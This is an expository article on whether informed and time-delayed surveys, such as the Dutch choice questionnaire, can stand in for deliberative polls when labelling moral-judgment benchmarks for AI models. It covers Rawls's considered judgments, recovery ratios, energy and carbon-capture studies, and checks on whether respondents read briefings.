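# Informed and time-delayed surveys as low-cost substitutes for deliberated moral judgment

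## What a considered moral judgment is and how to test a cheap substitute

Informed and time-delayed surveys are questionnaires that help people think before they give a final answer. Researchers may give respondents facts and arguments, make them wait before answering, ask for their reasons, or repeat the question some days later. They hope to get closer to what people would say after careful thought, at a fraction of the cost of bringing them together to discuss the issue. Most such surveys have been about public policy. Moral questions raise the same difficulty, because people may not stand by a quick answer to a hard moral question.

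A benchmark of AI models' values is a large set of questions or scenarios, called items, each with a label, meaning the human answer or spread of answers against which researchers score a model. The cheapest source of labels is a raw survey, in which people answer each question once, with no briefing, no delay and no request for reasons. For example, *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) uses 251,334 human judgments of everyday situations from an existing crowd-sourced collection, Social-Chemistry-101. It keeps only entries with a single annotator, so each judgment is one person's verdict. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) attribute the difficulty of building good moral labels to competing moral frameworks and pervasive bias. They drew labels from language models instead of human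 labellers, which worked well on existing benchmarks but cannot establish what people would think on reflection.

Full deliberation, in which people receive balanced information, question experts and discuss the issue in moderated groups before they answer, comes closer to a considered judgment, but it is slow. Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell's *Considered Opinions* describes a weekend in Manchester in April 1994 when 301 people deliberated about a single topic, crime, and answered 49 policy questions. At that rate, a benchmark of 5,000 items would take about a hundred weekends. It would actually take longer, because the 49 questions shared one briefing and one set of experts, while unrelated moral scenarios would each need their own. This is why there is interest in a substitute that takes a respondent a few minutes per item.

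### Considered judgments

The idea of a considered judgment comes from the American philosopher John Rawls. In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), he looked for reasonable moral principles in the verdicts of sensible people, and he set seven conditions for a verdict to count. The person judging must be safe from any consequences of the verdict and must not stand to gain from it. The case must involve an actual conflict of interests. A careful inquiry into the facts must come first, with a fair chance for everyone concerned to put their side. The person must feel certain of the verdict, and competent people must reach the same verdict on similar cases at other times and places. Finally, the verdict must be intuitive, meaning the person did not reach it by consciously applying an ethical principle.

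In his later, simpler account from 1971, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* summarises, Rawls held that people make considered judgments when they have the ability, the opportunity and the desire to decide rightly. They are reasonably well informed, are not frightened or upset, and do not stand to gain or lose from the result. For surveys, a considered judgment can be defined roughly as the answer a person gives after learning the relevant facts, weighing the reasons on each side and having time to reconsider.

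That is looser than the 1951 list, and the differences matter for moral surveys. Rawls excluded hypothetical cases, which would rule out many benchmark items and all sacrificial dilemmas, the invented problems in which harming one person would save several others. He wanted cases that people had already had a chance to reflect on, which a briefing only partly provides. He also held that if a third of competent judges decided a case one way, a third the other way and a third could not say, none of their verdicts would count as considered. A survey can report the three-way split, and that may be the most useful label for a contested item. The ban on consciously applied principles is hard to reconcile with asking respondents for their reasons. But Rawls imposed it to avoid circularity, because he meant to test principles against the verdicts, so someone who only wants to know what people think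 after reflection can drop it.

The conditions for a considered judgment concern how a person reaches an answer, not whether the answer is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone can meet Rawls's 1971 conditions and still be confidently and grossly wrong.

### Non-attitudes and the deliberative poll

Political scientists encountered the same problem in opinion polling. In 1964 Philip Converse called answers with no real opinion behind them "non-attitudes". According to Luskin and colleagues, Converse found that when interviewers asked people the same policy question two years apart, the answers correlated about as much as they would if a small group always gave the same answer and a much larger group answered at random. Others replied that people do hold steady opinions but surveys measure them badly.

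Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, reject both accounts. In 53 surveys, an average of 23% of respondents changed their answer when the same survey repeated a two-option question, usually about policies or candidates. Better wording did not reduce this figure. They attribute much of it to randomness in how people decide. The dispute matters for labels because, if Converse is right about an item, there is little opinion behind the raw answers to recover, and deliberation creates one. If Jenke and King are right, some switching will remain however well people have thought.

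The political scientist James Fishkin designed the deliberative poll as a remedy for thin opinions. An ordinary poll records what the public thinks now. The aim of a deliberative poll is to find out what the public would think if it were better informed and more engaged with the issue. Fishkin and Luskin (2005), in *Experimenting with a Democratic Ideal*, set out the procedure:

1. Organisers draw a random sample of the population, interview its members about the issue and invite them to an event, usually lasting a weekend.
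2. Those who accept receive a briefing booklet with the main arguments for and against each proposal. An advisory board of interested parties typically checks it for balance and accuracy.
3. At the event, participants talk in small groups, to which the organisers have assigned them at random. Trained moderators keep the talk civil, draw out the quiet members and see that every major argument gets a hearing.
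4. The groups form questions and put them to balanced panels of experts and politicians.
5. Participants answer the original questions again.

Many polls also include a random sample that does not deliberate, so that organisers can separate the effect of the event from the effect of the news. Fishkin and Luskin (2007), in *Deliberative polling*, describe a version with an extra questionnaire on arrival. The change from the first interview to the last then shows the effect of the whole process, including the reading and talking people do at home, while the change from arrival to departure shows the effect of the weekend.

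In Manchester the organisers interviewed 869 people and offered them £50 and a hotel weekend. The 301 who came spent a little over eleven hours in working sessions, about half of that time in small groups. They resembled those who did not come, except that they already knew somewhat more about law and politics.

### Deliberated answers as a standard

People who disagree about the right answer to a question can still agree on a fair way of reaching one. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, rely on this when they use deliberative polls to judge how chatbots influence political opinions. They add that participants learn, and that any who change their minds do so for reasons they accept. There is evidence that participants learn. In the Manchester poll, the share who knew that Britain had the largest prison population in Western Europe rose from 50% to 80%. Fishkin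 and Luskin report that, across several polls, the participants who knew most by the end accounted for a disproportionate part of the change in opinion. Opinions afterwards also followed more closely from people's own values and factual beliefs. All of this evidence concerns policy attitudes and comes from the people who devised the method.

In Manchester, 35 of 52 average answers moved by more than chance would readily explain, mostly towards less punishment and more protection for defendants. This counts against the view of some political scientists that people use shortcuts to reach roughly the opinions they would hold if they were well informed. Others think individual errors cancel out in the total. If either view is right, raw surveys already supply good labels and nobody needs a substitute. The Manchester evidence is limited to crime policy, and some of the movement may have had other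 causes because there was no randomly assigned control group. It leaves open whether people also use shortcuts to reach well-informed moral judgments.

Other critics fear that discussion makes opinions worse, because some groups have more influence and majorities grow more extreme. There is little evidence of this in the Manchester data. Across twenty small groups and five policy areas, about half the group averages moved away from the overall starting average and about half moved towards it.

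A harder objection to using deliberated answers as labels is that none of them is *the* correct one. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that such an answer expresses a hypothetical public will that no actual public holds, and that participants choose among options someone else has fixed. Hewitt and colleagues concede much of this. They accept that experts have to select the briefing material and cannot do so from a neutral standpoint, that the ideal comes from Western liberal democracy, and that results go out of date. They also accept that a chatbot might move people in the opposite direction from a deliberative poll by giving them better information. The same could happen with a survey briefing, and comparing it with deliberation would then make an improvement look like a failure. The deliberated answer is best treated as a reference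 point, with large disagreements examined one by one.

### Facts, time, reasons and repetition

Fishkin and Luskin trace deliberation to weighing, which a person can do alone or with others, although they reserve the word "deliberation" for weighing through discussion. A survey might reproduce the solitary part, and researchers have four low-cost ways to attempt this. They can supply facts in a briefing, which may be a text, a video or a dialogue; a survey that does this without group discussion is an informed survey. They can give respondents time to think, or require them to take it. They can ask for reasons, or warn respondents that they will have to explain their answers. They can also repeat the question after an interval, which is called a retest.

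In full deliberation, participants also hear arguments from strangers quite unlike the people they normally talk to, and they can put their own questions to an expert. The group also influences them. Luskin and colleagues tested for this in Manchester. After controlling for each participant's starting position, they detected an influence from the group's average starting position in two of the five policy areas, and from the participant's knowledge at the end in four. So some of the difference between the results of a cheap survey and a deliberative poll may come from conformity, which isn't worth reproducing.

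Participants in a deliberative poll get everything at once, so it is hard to say which part produces its effects. In *Disaggregating Deliberation's Effects*, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues tried to separate the effects in a 2002 poll in and around New Haven, Connecticut. They paid 133 people $200 each to spend a weekend on two local issues, the level of airport service and the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Half the groups were randomly assigned to start with the airport and half with the tax question, and everyone answered the questionnaire before switching issues. At that point, the two halves differed only in which issue they had discussed on site.

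The formal discussion accounted for much of the change on one issue but not on the other, and Farrar and colleagues suggest that it matters more for issues that get less public attention. On the issue where it mattered less, much of the change presumably came from the booklet and from reading and talking at home. A survey can provide a briefing and a few days to think, so the result is mildly encouraging for low-cost designs, at least on familiar policy issues.

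### Testing a substitute

Suppose researchers put the same item to three groups. One answers a raw survey, one goes through the cheap design and one deliberates. Compared with the raw survey, the cheap design should move approval in the same direction as deliberation does, and by a similar amount. Across many items, ranking the actions by approval should also give the same order after the cheap design as after deliberation. This is a lenient test, because nearly everyone condemns some acts and accepts others, however little they have thought, so a raw survey may well pass it too. A stricter test is to rank the items by how far approval moved from the raw survey and check whether those rankings match.

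The change must also go beyond what a plain retest produces. People switch answers even when nobody has told them anything new, as Jenke and King's 23% shows. Random switches tend to cancel out in the average, but the average may also shift because answering once made people think about the question, or because of events between the two surveys. A study therefore needs a control group that answers twice with nothing in between.

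The recovery ratio puts the size of the change into one number. Let s, p and d be the shares approving in the raw, substitute and deliberated conditions. Then

recovery ratio = (p − s) / (d − s).

Suppose 40% approve in the raw survey, 49% after the cheap design and 55% after deliberation. The cheap design has then reproduced 9 of the 15 percentage points of the shift, a ratio of 0.6. Some other invented cases show how the ratio varies.

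| Raw (s) | Substitute (p) | Deliberated (d) | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 49% | 55% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 61% | 55% | 1.4 (overshoots) |
| 40% | 34% | 55% | −0.4 (wrong direction) |
| 40% | 43% | 41% | 3 |
| 40% | 38% | 41% | −2 |

A retest group can change how we interpret the ratio. If people who answer twice with no other intervention go from 40% to 43%, the cheap design accounts for only six points of its nine-point change. If the deliberators would also have shifted three points just from answering twice, the ratio falls to 6/12, or 0.5.

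The last two rows of the table are meaningless because deliberation moved approval by only one point, and dividing by one point turns trivial differences into large ratios. Sampling error makes this worse, and it is a problem even when the shift is large. With three separate samples of 300 people each, shares of 40%, 49% and 55% give a 95% interval for the ratio of roughly 0.1 to 1.1, which includes both near-failure and complete success. With 3,000 people in each condition, the interval narrows to about 0.45 to 0.75.

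Few studies could do that for every item. It makes more sense to pool the items, plot the substitute's shift against the deliberated shift, and take the slope of the line. The two shifts should be measured from separate raw samples, because errors in a shared sample would push both shifts the same way and make the substitute look better than it is.

In Manchester, d was close to s on a policy question with an obvious moral core. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether death is the most appropriate sentence for some crimes, and the average was 3.80 before deliberation and 3.79 after it. Computed on averages, the recovery ratio would be −5 for a substitute that raised the figure by 0.05 and 5 for one that lowered it by 0.05, even though both changes are negligible.

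Yet only 58% of participants gave the same answer both times, and 21% switched sides or moved into or out of the neutral middle. Jenke and King's respondents switched at about the same rate with no treatment at all, though the comparison is loose because the question formats differ. Without a retest group, we can't tell how much of the movement came from deliberating.

A low-cost survey can also match the average result of deliberation while differing on many individuals' judgments. Suppose 50 of 100 people approve of an act. Deliberation leads 20 of them to stop approving and 20 others to start, while the survey changes nobody's mind. Both end at 50% approval, but their results differ for 40 people. In *Deliberation and Net Attitude Change*, Han, Fishkin and Luskin argue that net change is what matters for democracy because policy follows the totals, and they found that statistically significant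 net change was the norm across 22 deliberative polls. A benchmark builder can take the same view if the label is only the share of people who approve, but a matching total is not enough if the labels are meant to show what particular groups think.

The chatbot experiment by Hewitt and colleagues, again on policy opinions, shows that a substitute can roughly match deliberation on which proposals gain support but not on how disagreement changes. They measured the opinions of 4,088 Americans on 65 proposals from four earlier deliberative polls, before and after a short conversation with a chatbot. Proposals that had gained support in the polls tended to gain it after the conversations too, but not in a control group that chatted about travel. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinion fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the chats, although that rise was not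 clearly larger than in the control group. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican narrowed by 0.31 points in the polls and hardly changed after the chats.

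## The choice questionnaire and how it informs respondents

Three Dutch researchers, Willem Saris, Peter Neijens and Jan de Ridder, developed the choice questionnaire, an informed survey in which people rate each consequence of each option and then choose between the options. Nearly all the evidence about it concerns policy opinions, mostly on energy. The procedure still deserves a close look because it adds tasks meant to make people use the information they are given.

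### The Dutch energy debate of 1983

The Dutch government launched a national debate on whether to use more nuclear power after meeting substantial opposition to it outside parliament. *An instrument for collecting informed opinions* (Neijens, de Ridder and Saris, 1992) describes how a steering committee, with members from parties on different sides, organised the debate. The committee consulted interested organisations and action groups, held public hearings on disputed points and wrote an interim report. The survey followed, with a briefing based on that report, and the committee decided the briefing's final wording.

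The design drew on decision analysis, a theory of choice that breaks each option down into its consequences for cost, health, the environment and so on, each with some probability. Respondents considered six ways to meet the demand for electricity: set amounts of natural gas, oil, coal, nuclear power or wind energy, and a plan to save energy. They had to pick three, so nobody could reject every option. Any three would meet the demand, which made 20 possible combinations.

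The survey went as follows:

1. An interviewer visited, asked some background questions and took the respondent through an example.
2. The interviewer left a booklet for the respondent to complete at home within a week.
3. For each option, the respondent read a card with six to nine statements. Each statement described one consequence and, as far as anyone knew, how likely it was. If experts disagreed, the statement gave their different views, and the back of the card explained the dispute.
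4. The respondent decided whether each consequence mattered at all. If it did, they called it an advantage or a disadvantage and gave it a number, with 400 standing for one that was "neither great nor small".
5. They added up the advantages of each option, and separately the disadvantages.
6. With all six cards and their totals at hand, they chose three options. They could use the totals or ignore them.

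The left side of the table below lists the gas card's six statements in shortened form. The statements about wind and all the ratings are invented.

| Extra natural gas | Rating | Wind energy | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly dearer electricity | −200 | Dearer electricity | −500 |
| More income for the treasury | +400 | No fuel to buy abroad | +400 |
| Less gas left for heating and cooking | −300 | Less air pollution than now | +600 |
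| Slight addition to the climate risk | −500 | Turbines change the landscape | −200 |
| Very slight air pollution | unimportant | Output varies with the weather | −200 |
| Very slight acid rain | −100 | Noise for people nearby | unimportant |
| Total advantages | 400 | Total advantages | 1,000 |
| Total disadvantages | 1,100 | Total disadvantages | 900 |

The researchers did not tell respondents to subtract one total from the other, but did so themselves afterwards. For this respondent, gas scores −700 and wind +100. The researchers would score the other four options the same way and call the choice consistent if the respondent had picked the three highest-scoring options. Someone with these ratings might still prefer gas to wind, perhaps for a reason that appears on neither card, and the choice might then count as inconsistent.

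### What the 1983 evaluation found

The task was long, but 80.7% of the 1,574 people who took part in the first interview in May 1983 completed every part of it. Nearly 7% handed the booklet back blank, and others stopped partway through. The completion figure excludes 33 people who finished, because the interviewers could not establish that they had filled in the booklet themselves. Younger and better-educated people were somewhat more likely to finish, but age and education together explained only 5% of the variation in participation.

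To see whether the booklet changed people's choices, Neijens and colleagues asked a separate random sample the same question in face-to-face interviews, without giving them any information. Compared with respondents who had used the booklet, this group chose coal and oil, the familiar fuels, more often and saving energy, wind and nuclear power less often. They then received the booklet, rated the consequences at home and chose again. 48% picked a different combination, with 40% replacing one of their three options and 8% replacing two. The overall distribution of choices also shifted by more than chance would readily explain.

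Some of that 48% is probably ordinary switching. The study had no group that chose twice without information in between, and with 20 combinations, the random changes that Jenke and King describe could easily occur. The change in the overall distribution is better evidence that the booklet influenced choices.

Neijens and colleagues also wanted to know which part of the procedure made people's choices more informed. They compared four situations, counting a choice as informed if it was consistent with the person's own ratings. Someone choosing at random would be consistent one time in twenty.

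| What people had when they chose | Consistent choices | People |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 37% | 300 |
| The information, written as a continuous text | 48% | 299 |
| The information on cards, and their own ratings | 57% | 300 |
| The same, plus totals for each option | 68% | 1,243 |

On these figures, information alone helps only partly, since more than half of the people who just read it still chose against their own later ratings. Sociometric Research Foundation's *The Choice Questionnaire*, a summary from the organisation behind the method, gives more than 70% for the full procedure and 30% for information alone. The 1992 figures are safer to use because the paper explains where they come from.

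Consistency would mean little if the ratings merely repeated a preference that people already had. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, might rate everything about it badly, which psychologists call a halo effect. Neijens and colleagues rejected the idea of a halo because it would have made ratings of different consequences of the same option correlate strongly, and the average correlation was 0.20. Some pairs of ratings for gas, oil and coal correlated at around 0.7, but those cards had several similar statements about climate, air pollution and acid rain.

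The test rules out a strong halo, but it could have missed a moderate one. On nuclear power, the option that had started the debate, every pair of ratings correlated positively, by 0.25 on average. This is weak for any one pair, but it adds up over a whole card. If eight ratings all correlate with one another at 0.25, something they have in common accounts for about 73% of the variation in their total. That common factor could be prejudice, or it could be that some people write larger numbers for every disadvantage.

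### How far the consistency figures can be trusted

The rise from 37% to 68%, in steps of about ten points each, mixes comparisons within one group and between different groups. The rows for no information and for ratings describe the same 300 people, at their first and second choices, while the other two rows describe other people. Those 300 had already named a choice in front of an interviewer, and some may have stuck to it out of loyalty. If so, their second choices were less consistent than they would otherwise have been, which makes the totals look more useful than they were.

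The last step is also somewhat circular, because the researchers calculated the score from the same totals that respondents had in front of them. Some of the 11 extra points may reflect arithmetic more than thought. Because the samples were small, the nine-point gain from rating the consequences is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 1 to 17 points.

One bias may work the other way. People who received no information, or who only read it, rated the consequences after choosing. They could have adjusted their ratings to justify their choice, which would make them look more consistent than they were and hide some of the method's benefit. We cannot tell from these data which bias was larger.

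The comparison also mixes the effect of information with the effect of time. The people without information answered on the spot, whereas everyone else had a booklet at home and could think it over, look things up or discuss it with other people. The gain from 37% to 48% therefore reflects the combined effect of information and time, and a researcher who shows the same text on a screen for three minutes may not see the same gain.

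A more basic problem is that consistency is not the same as considered judgment. A person can rate every consequence in line with a prejudice and choose accordingly. Another person may think hard and refuse to accept a small risk of catastrophe in exchange for cheaper electricity, whatever the ratings add up to, and the scoring would count that as a failure. The evaluation had no group that deliberated about the same six options, so it provides the raw and substitute figures for a recovery ratio but not the deliberated figure. Researchers compared the questionnaire with group discussion only later, using focus groups on carbon capture.

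The 1983 study establishes only that most of a national sample will work through a long briefing at home, that many will choose differently afterwards, and that respondents use the information better when they have to respond to it piece by piece.

### The 1993–94 version

The Dutch government later commissioned a new energy survey, and the researchers renamed the method the information-and-choice questionnaire. *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* (Van Knippenberg and Daamen, 1996) describes the changes. Between December 1993 and January 1994, interviewers with computers visited 991 people, who worked through the whole questionnaire during the visit. They practised on a fictitious problem, then chose two of six ways to generate electricity. The six options included coal plants that capture most of their carbon dioxide, and only ten pairs were permitted.

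The ratings became simpler too. Respondents gave each consequence a whole number from −9, an extreme disadvantage, to +9, an extreme advantage, with 0 for anything irrelevant. The computer calculated the totals. A card for ordinary coal plants covered accidents at the plant, deaths in mining and transport, acid rain, the greenhouse effect, ash and the world's coal stocks. It described consequences in concrete terms, such as a few deaths a year from extracting and transporting the extra coal.

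About half of the respondents chose the combination with their own highest score, compared with the 10% expected from random choice and the 68% found in 1983. The week at home may explain part of the drop from 1983, but the two surveys also differed in many other ways, including the rating scale and the number of combinations, so the size of its effect is unknown. Van Knippenberg and Daamen also questioned some respondents again two months later and looked at differences by education.

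Critics had meanwhile suggested that people might have changed their choices for other reasons: because the procedure was demanding, because they had spent longer on the issue, or because they knew they were taking part in something new. *A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions* (1997) answered much of this criticism by reporting that people who received different information made different choices.

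### Carbon capture

Carbon capture and storage (trapping carbon dioxide from power stations or factories and putting it underground) suited the method because the public knew almost nothing about it. *Public perceptions and preferences regarding large scale implementation of six CO2 capture* (De Best-Waldhober and Daamen, 2006) reports the largest exercise. In November and December 2004, 995 Dutch people filled in a computer questionnaire at home about six technologies, each of which would cut national emissions by 20%.

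Preparing the questionnaire took a lot of work. Three experts helped define the problem. The researchers then interviewed fourteen experts for three to four hours each, and doctoral students searched the literature for missing figures on prices and storage. The experts then checked most of the information, psychologists put it into plain language, and an independent committee reviewed the result. The researchers wanted average respondents to finish within one hour and slower ones within two. Instructions and background took up half of the average respondent's hour, which left five minutes, or about a page, for each technology.

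To fit the page, the researchers left out any consequence that all six technologies shared. They also left out statements that something would not happen, arguing that if the card for coal mentions deaths in the mines and the card for gas says there are none, the same fact counts twice. They described most consequences as changes from the present situation, for example as a percentage change in the household energy bill.

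People who had worked through the briefing gave the six technologies average grades between 5.9 and 6.5 out of 10. In Dutch schools, a 6 is a bare pass. Depending on the technology, between 1.4% and 6.4% found it so unacceptable that they would consider taking action against it. Small fuel cells that turn natural gas into electricity and heat got the highest grade, 6.5. Respondents rated their consequences on the scale from −9 to +9, giving averages of 6.5 for lower greenhouse emissions, 6.1 for the effect on acid rain, −3.9 for the price and −3.2 for reliance on imported gas.

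Even so, the ratings only moderately predicted the overall grades. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen suggest that the cards lacked some arguments that mattered to respondents, or that respondents had not fully made up their minds. Either would be a serious problem for a moral survey. If experts who spent hours listing the effects of a fuel cell left out things ordinary people cared about, someone drafting a moral briefing in an afternoon will probably leave out more.

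A parallel survey of 327 people, who were not briefed at first, shows the problem the method had to overcome. Depending on the technology, between 60% and 91% admitted that they had never heard of it, yet most of the sample graded it anyway. When people graded the same technologies again within twelve minutes, the first grade explained only 9% of the variation in the second. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen conclude that such answers are "totally worthless" for predicting what the public will think.

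Applying that verdict to moral questions would require more evidence. Most people have thought about lying, theft and broken promises, but few had ever thought about storing carbon dioxide in coal beds. Raw answers to familiar moral questions are therefore likely to reflect more thought. Raw answers about unfamiliar cases, such as a new reproductive technology or the treatment of digital minds, may reflect almost as little thought as those about carbon storage.

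The list of options matters as much as the text about them. All six technologies in the 2004 survey involved carbon capture, so respondents could not choose an alternative such as wind turbines. De Best-Waldhober, Daamen and colleagues (2009), in *Informed public opinions on CCS in comparison to other mitigation options*, gave 971 people a wider choice of seven ways to cut emissions. Both groups were well briefed, but the second group's opinions of carbon capture were less favourable. A moral question limits considered answers in the same way if it offers two courses of action when most people would look for a third.

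Work on the method continued in the Netherlands. *Informed public opinions* (Mastop, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues, 2014) reports another information-and-choice questionnaire, from a research programme on carbon capture.

### Policymaking simulations

A related kind of informed survey is in regular use in the United States. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland runs "policymaking simulations", in which members of the public put themselves in the position of an elected official. According to *What is a Policymaking Simulation?*, by the program's partner organisation Voice of the People, respondents read a short briefing on an issue and the proposals for dealing with it, evaluate arguments for and against each proposal, and then recommend what their representatives should do. They respond online and can take as long as they like.

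In the choice questionnaire, Dutch respondents rated consequences, which were described as neutrally as possible. Respondents in a simulation instead rate arguments that advocates might really use, and their ratings are not added up. In the 1990s, the American Talk Issues Foundation used a similar format over the telephone, but de Best-Waldhober and Daamen point out that it gave people no time to think.

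Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a recent simulation on AI, in which 1,202 adults took part between 30 July and 7 August 2025. They came from opt-in commercial panels, and the response rate was 7.9%. According to the program's statement of the results (Program for Public Consultation, 2025), majorities in both parties were receptive to the argument that regulation may harm innovation, but still backed five proposals in Congress to regulate AI and an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The program uses the same format for many other topics. Voice of the People's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026) draws on surveys in politically contested areas and finds agreement between the parties on over a dozen issues, from healthcare costs to the risks of AI.

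These results show that the format works for policy questions with online samples of ordinary size. Researchers cannot tell from final support alone whether the briefing and the arguments changed anyone's mind. They also need a comparable sample that answers the same questions without seeing either, as in the Dutch studies. The AI survey does show, however, that people can find an argument persuasive and still decide against it, which totals of support would not reveal.

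### Moral disputes that are not about consequences

The closest the choice questionnaire has come to a moral question is a 1996 study of euthanasia in the United States by Alcser and colleagues. De Best-Waldhober and Daamen list it among the applications where informed and uninformed opinions differed less than they did in the Dutch energy surveys. One possible reason is that people had already thought about euthanasia and learned little from the briefing. Another is that the briefing covered matters that did not affect their answers.

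An invented case illustrates the second possibility. A woman promised her dying brother that she would burn his diaries unread. After his death, a museum asks for them. Nobody living will suffer if she hands them over, and historians will learn a good deal. Two people can agree on all these facts and still disagree about what she should do, because one thinks a promise to the dead is binding and the other does not. A briefing on the consequences would not settle their dispute, and it might bias respondents, since nearly every consequence it could list is a reason to give the museum the diaries.

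The obvious remedy is to put reasons on the cards next to consequences, such as that she gave her word, that he trusted her, and that he can no longer release her from the promise. Choosing those reasons is harder than choosing facts. The steering committee of 1983 could ask experts about the price of gas and print both views when they disagreed. But no expert can certify that a promise to the dead is a relevant consideration, and some philosophers would deny it. The best substitute is probably to collect reasons from people who disagree about the case and include any that either side finds important. Respondents can then mark the reasons they reject as unimportant, as the Dutch respondents could.

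Adding up the ratings is a greater difficulty. On the scale from −9 to +9, someone who believes that the promise settles the matter can rate breaking it no lower than −9, and two benefits rated +5 each will outweigh it. The 1983 scale had no such limit in principle, so a respondent could have written 100,000, though probably few would have. Totals also depend on how the author divides up the considerations. If the card lists the benefits to historians, museum visitors and the family separately, three ratings for benefits are added against a single rating for the promise.

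So a moral version should let people mark a reason as decisive, and it should probably drop the totals. Dropping them could reduce consistency, which was 11 points higher with the totals in 1983. But that gain is only worth having if weighing and adding is the right way to decide, which moral philosophers dispute. Asking people to add up may even push them towards judging acts by their results. Researchers could test this by giving the totals to only half of a sample and checking whether that half approves more often of, say, harming one person to save several.

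The rules that kept the carbon-capture cards short would also need to change. One rule was to describe each consequence as a change from the present, which treats the present as neutral. In many moral problems, one option is to do nothing, and the disagreement is about whether that option is neutral. The rule against mentioning what will not happen is also a problem, because the most important fact about a case may be that nobody consented or that nobody will ever find out.

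Finally, a moral choice questionnaire would have to be judged by direct comparison with people who had deliberated about the same items, rather than by whether respondents' choices match the sum of their ratings. Most benchmark items ask people to approve or disapprove of a single act. With only two answers, someone choosing blindly is consistent half the time, compared with one time in twenty in the 1983 questionnaire, so a briefing has much less room to improve consistency. And for anyone who treats a promise as decisive, consistency with a sum of ratings is no sign of careful thought.

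## Whether respondents read and understand the briefing

A briefing can only help respondents who read and understand it. The Dutch energy surveys made the text fairly hard to skip, because respondents had to rate each consequence before they chose. In an ordinary online survey, someone can scroll past the briefing, click an answer and collect the payment. Before using briefed respondents' answers as moral labels, researchers need to know how many people read and understood the text, and whether a human read it at all.

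### How many people read a briefing

Rettig and Blom (2024), in *Investigating Respondent Attention to Experimental Text Lengths*, measured whether people read the text before a survey question. In November 2018, they asked 4,026 members of a randomly sampled German online panel how they would vote if Germany held a referendum on leaving the European Union. The text above the question asked them to click on the panel's logo instead of answering. The logo normally did nothing, so anyone who clicked on it had almost certainly read the request. Some people saw only the request, which was 58 words long. Others saw it near the end of one, two or four paragraphs about the issue, and the longest version was 347 words.

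| Text above the question | Clicked on the logo | Spent at least 0.3 seconds per word |
|---|---|---|
| Request only | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| One paragraph | 64.9% | 59.7% |
| Two paragraphs | 57.5% | 52.0% |
| Four paragraphs | 41.1% | 32.2% |

So most people did not read four paragraphs to the end, and many briefings are longer than that. This result may understate how much people would read in a moral survey. Most Germans could say how they would vote on EU membership without reading anything, but respondents have to read an unfamiliar moral case before they can judge it. They could still skip the arguments that follow it. Some people may also have read the request and deliberately ignored it, as a few respondents did in earlier research cited by Rettig and Blom.

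Failure rates vary widely between checks, from less than 1% to well over 50% of respondents in a test by the polling firm Morning Consult. YouGov found that more people pass a check if it comes later in the survey or has no line break. A pass rate from one survey is therefore a poor predictor of how many people will read the briefing in another.

### What each check detects

Time on the page is the easiest measure to collect because survey software already records it. A very short time is good evidence of skipping, but a cutoff is hard to choose. Rettig and Blom tried 0.3 seconds per word, or 200 words a minute. This gave a different result from the logo test for 17% of respondents: 10% were "too fast" but clicked on the logo, and 7% took long enough but did not click. Highly educated people made up 44% of the fast readers who clicked, compared with 33% of the whole sample. The cutoff would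 have excluded many capable readers and kept people who left the page open while doing something else.

A trick instruction, such as the request to click on the logo, shows that someone read that sentence, but not whether they understood the rest. Factual manipulation checks are better at showing understanding. Kane and Barabas (2019), in *No Harm in Checking*, define these as objective questions about key elements of an experiment. For the dying brother's diaries, one might be "What did he ask his sister to do?" In their replications of published experiments, Kane and Barabas found that people could answer such questions just as well after giving their main answer as before it. They recommend asking the questions afterward, so that the check cannot influence the main answer.

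Kane and Barabas also found that passing a factual check was only weakly related to passing a trick instruction, so the two checks pick out different people. Factual checks seem more useful for briefings. Lundmark (2025), in *Do Attention Checks Work in Removing Thoughtless Responding*, compared people who passed and failed various checks across a large set of experiments. Treatments had larger effects on people who passed manipulation checks, but the effects did not differ between people who passed and failed a subtle trick instruction.

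Guessing inflates the pass rate of a multiple-choice check. If 60% of people know the answer and the rest guess among four options, about 70% will get it right. A knowledge quiz with a control group can correct for this. If 25% of people who never saw the briefing get the question right, the briefing raised the figure from 25% to 70%, which is 45 of a possible 75 points, or 60%. The control group also shows how many people already knew the fact. But the correction can't identify which individuals learned something.

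None of these methods is good at revealing how people misunderstood a text. To find out, researchers can ask a few people to think aloud as they read the briefing and answer. An interviewer might discover that several of them took "burn the diaries unread" to mean that the sister could read them first. Such interviews help researchers fix a briefing before the main survey, but researchers learn little from them about how many people will read it at home, because hardly anyone skips a text with an interviewer listening. Talking through a moral problem may also change people's answers.

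Respondents may remember every fact but use none of them when choosing, as the Dutch survey of 1983 suggested. A better test of use is to change one morally relevant fact for a random half of the sample, such as whether the brother had ever shown the diaries to anyone. If approval differs between the halves, at least some people used the fact. If it does not, they may have missed the fact or thought it irrelevant, so the test works best alongside a factual check.

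### Being offered a briefing and reading it

Suppose 60% of a sample read the briefing, and reading it raises their approval of an act by 10 percentage points. The other 40% don't change. The average shift is then 0.6 × 10, or 6 points, which is the effect of being offered the briefing and understates the effect of reading it.

If researchers randomly decide who gets the briefing, they can directly measure the average shift it causes, here 6 points. Dividing by the share who read it gives the average effect on readers: 6 / 0.6 = 10 points. This assumes that an unread briefing has no effect and that the check counted readers correctly. If only half of those given the briefing had read it, the effect on readers would be 12 points.

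A label based on everyone who was offered the briefing reflects the 6-point shift, because 40% of respondents answered without reading the briefing. If full deliberation would move approval by 15 points, the recovery ratio is 0.4. Using the readers' 10-point shift instead would raise the ratio to 0.67, but this is valid only if readers and non-readers would respond to deliberation in the same way. The distinction also matters when informed surveys are compared directly with group deliberation, since one such trial let a group skip the materials.

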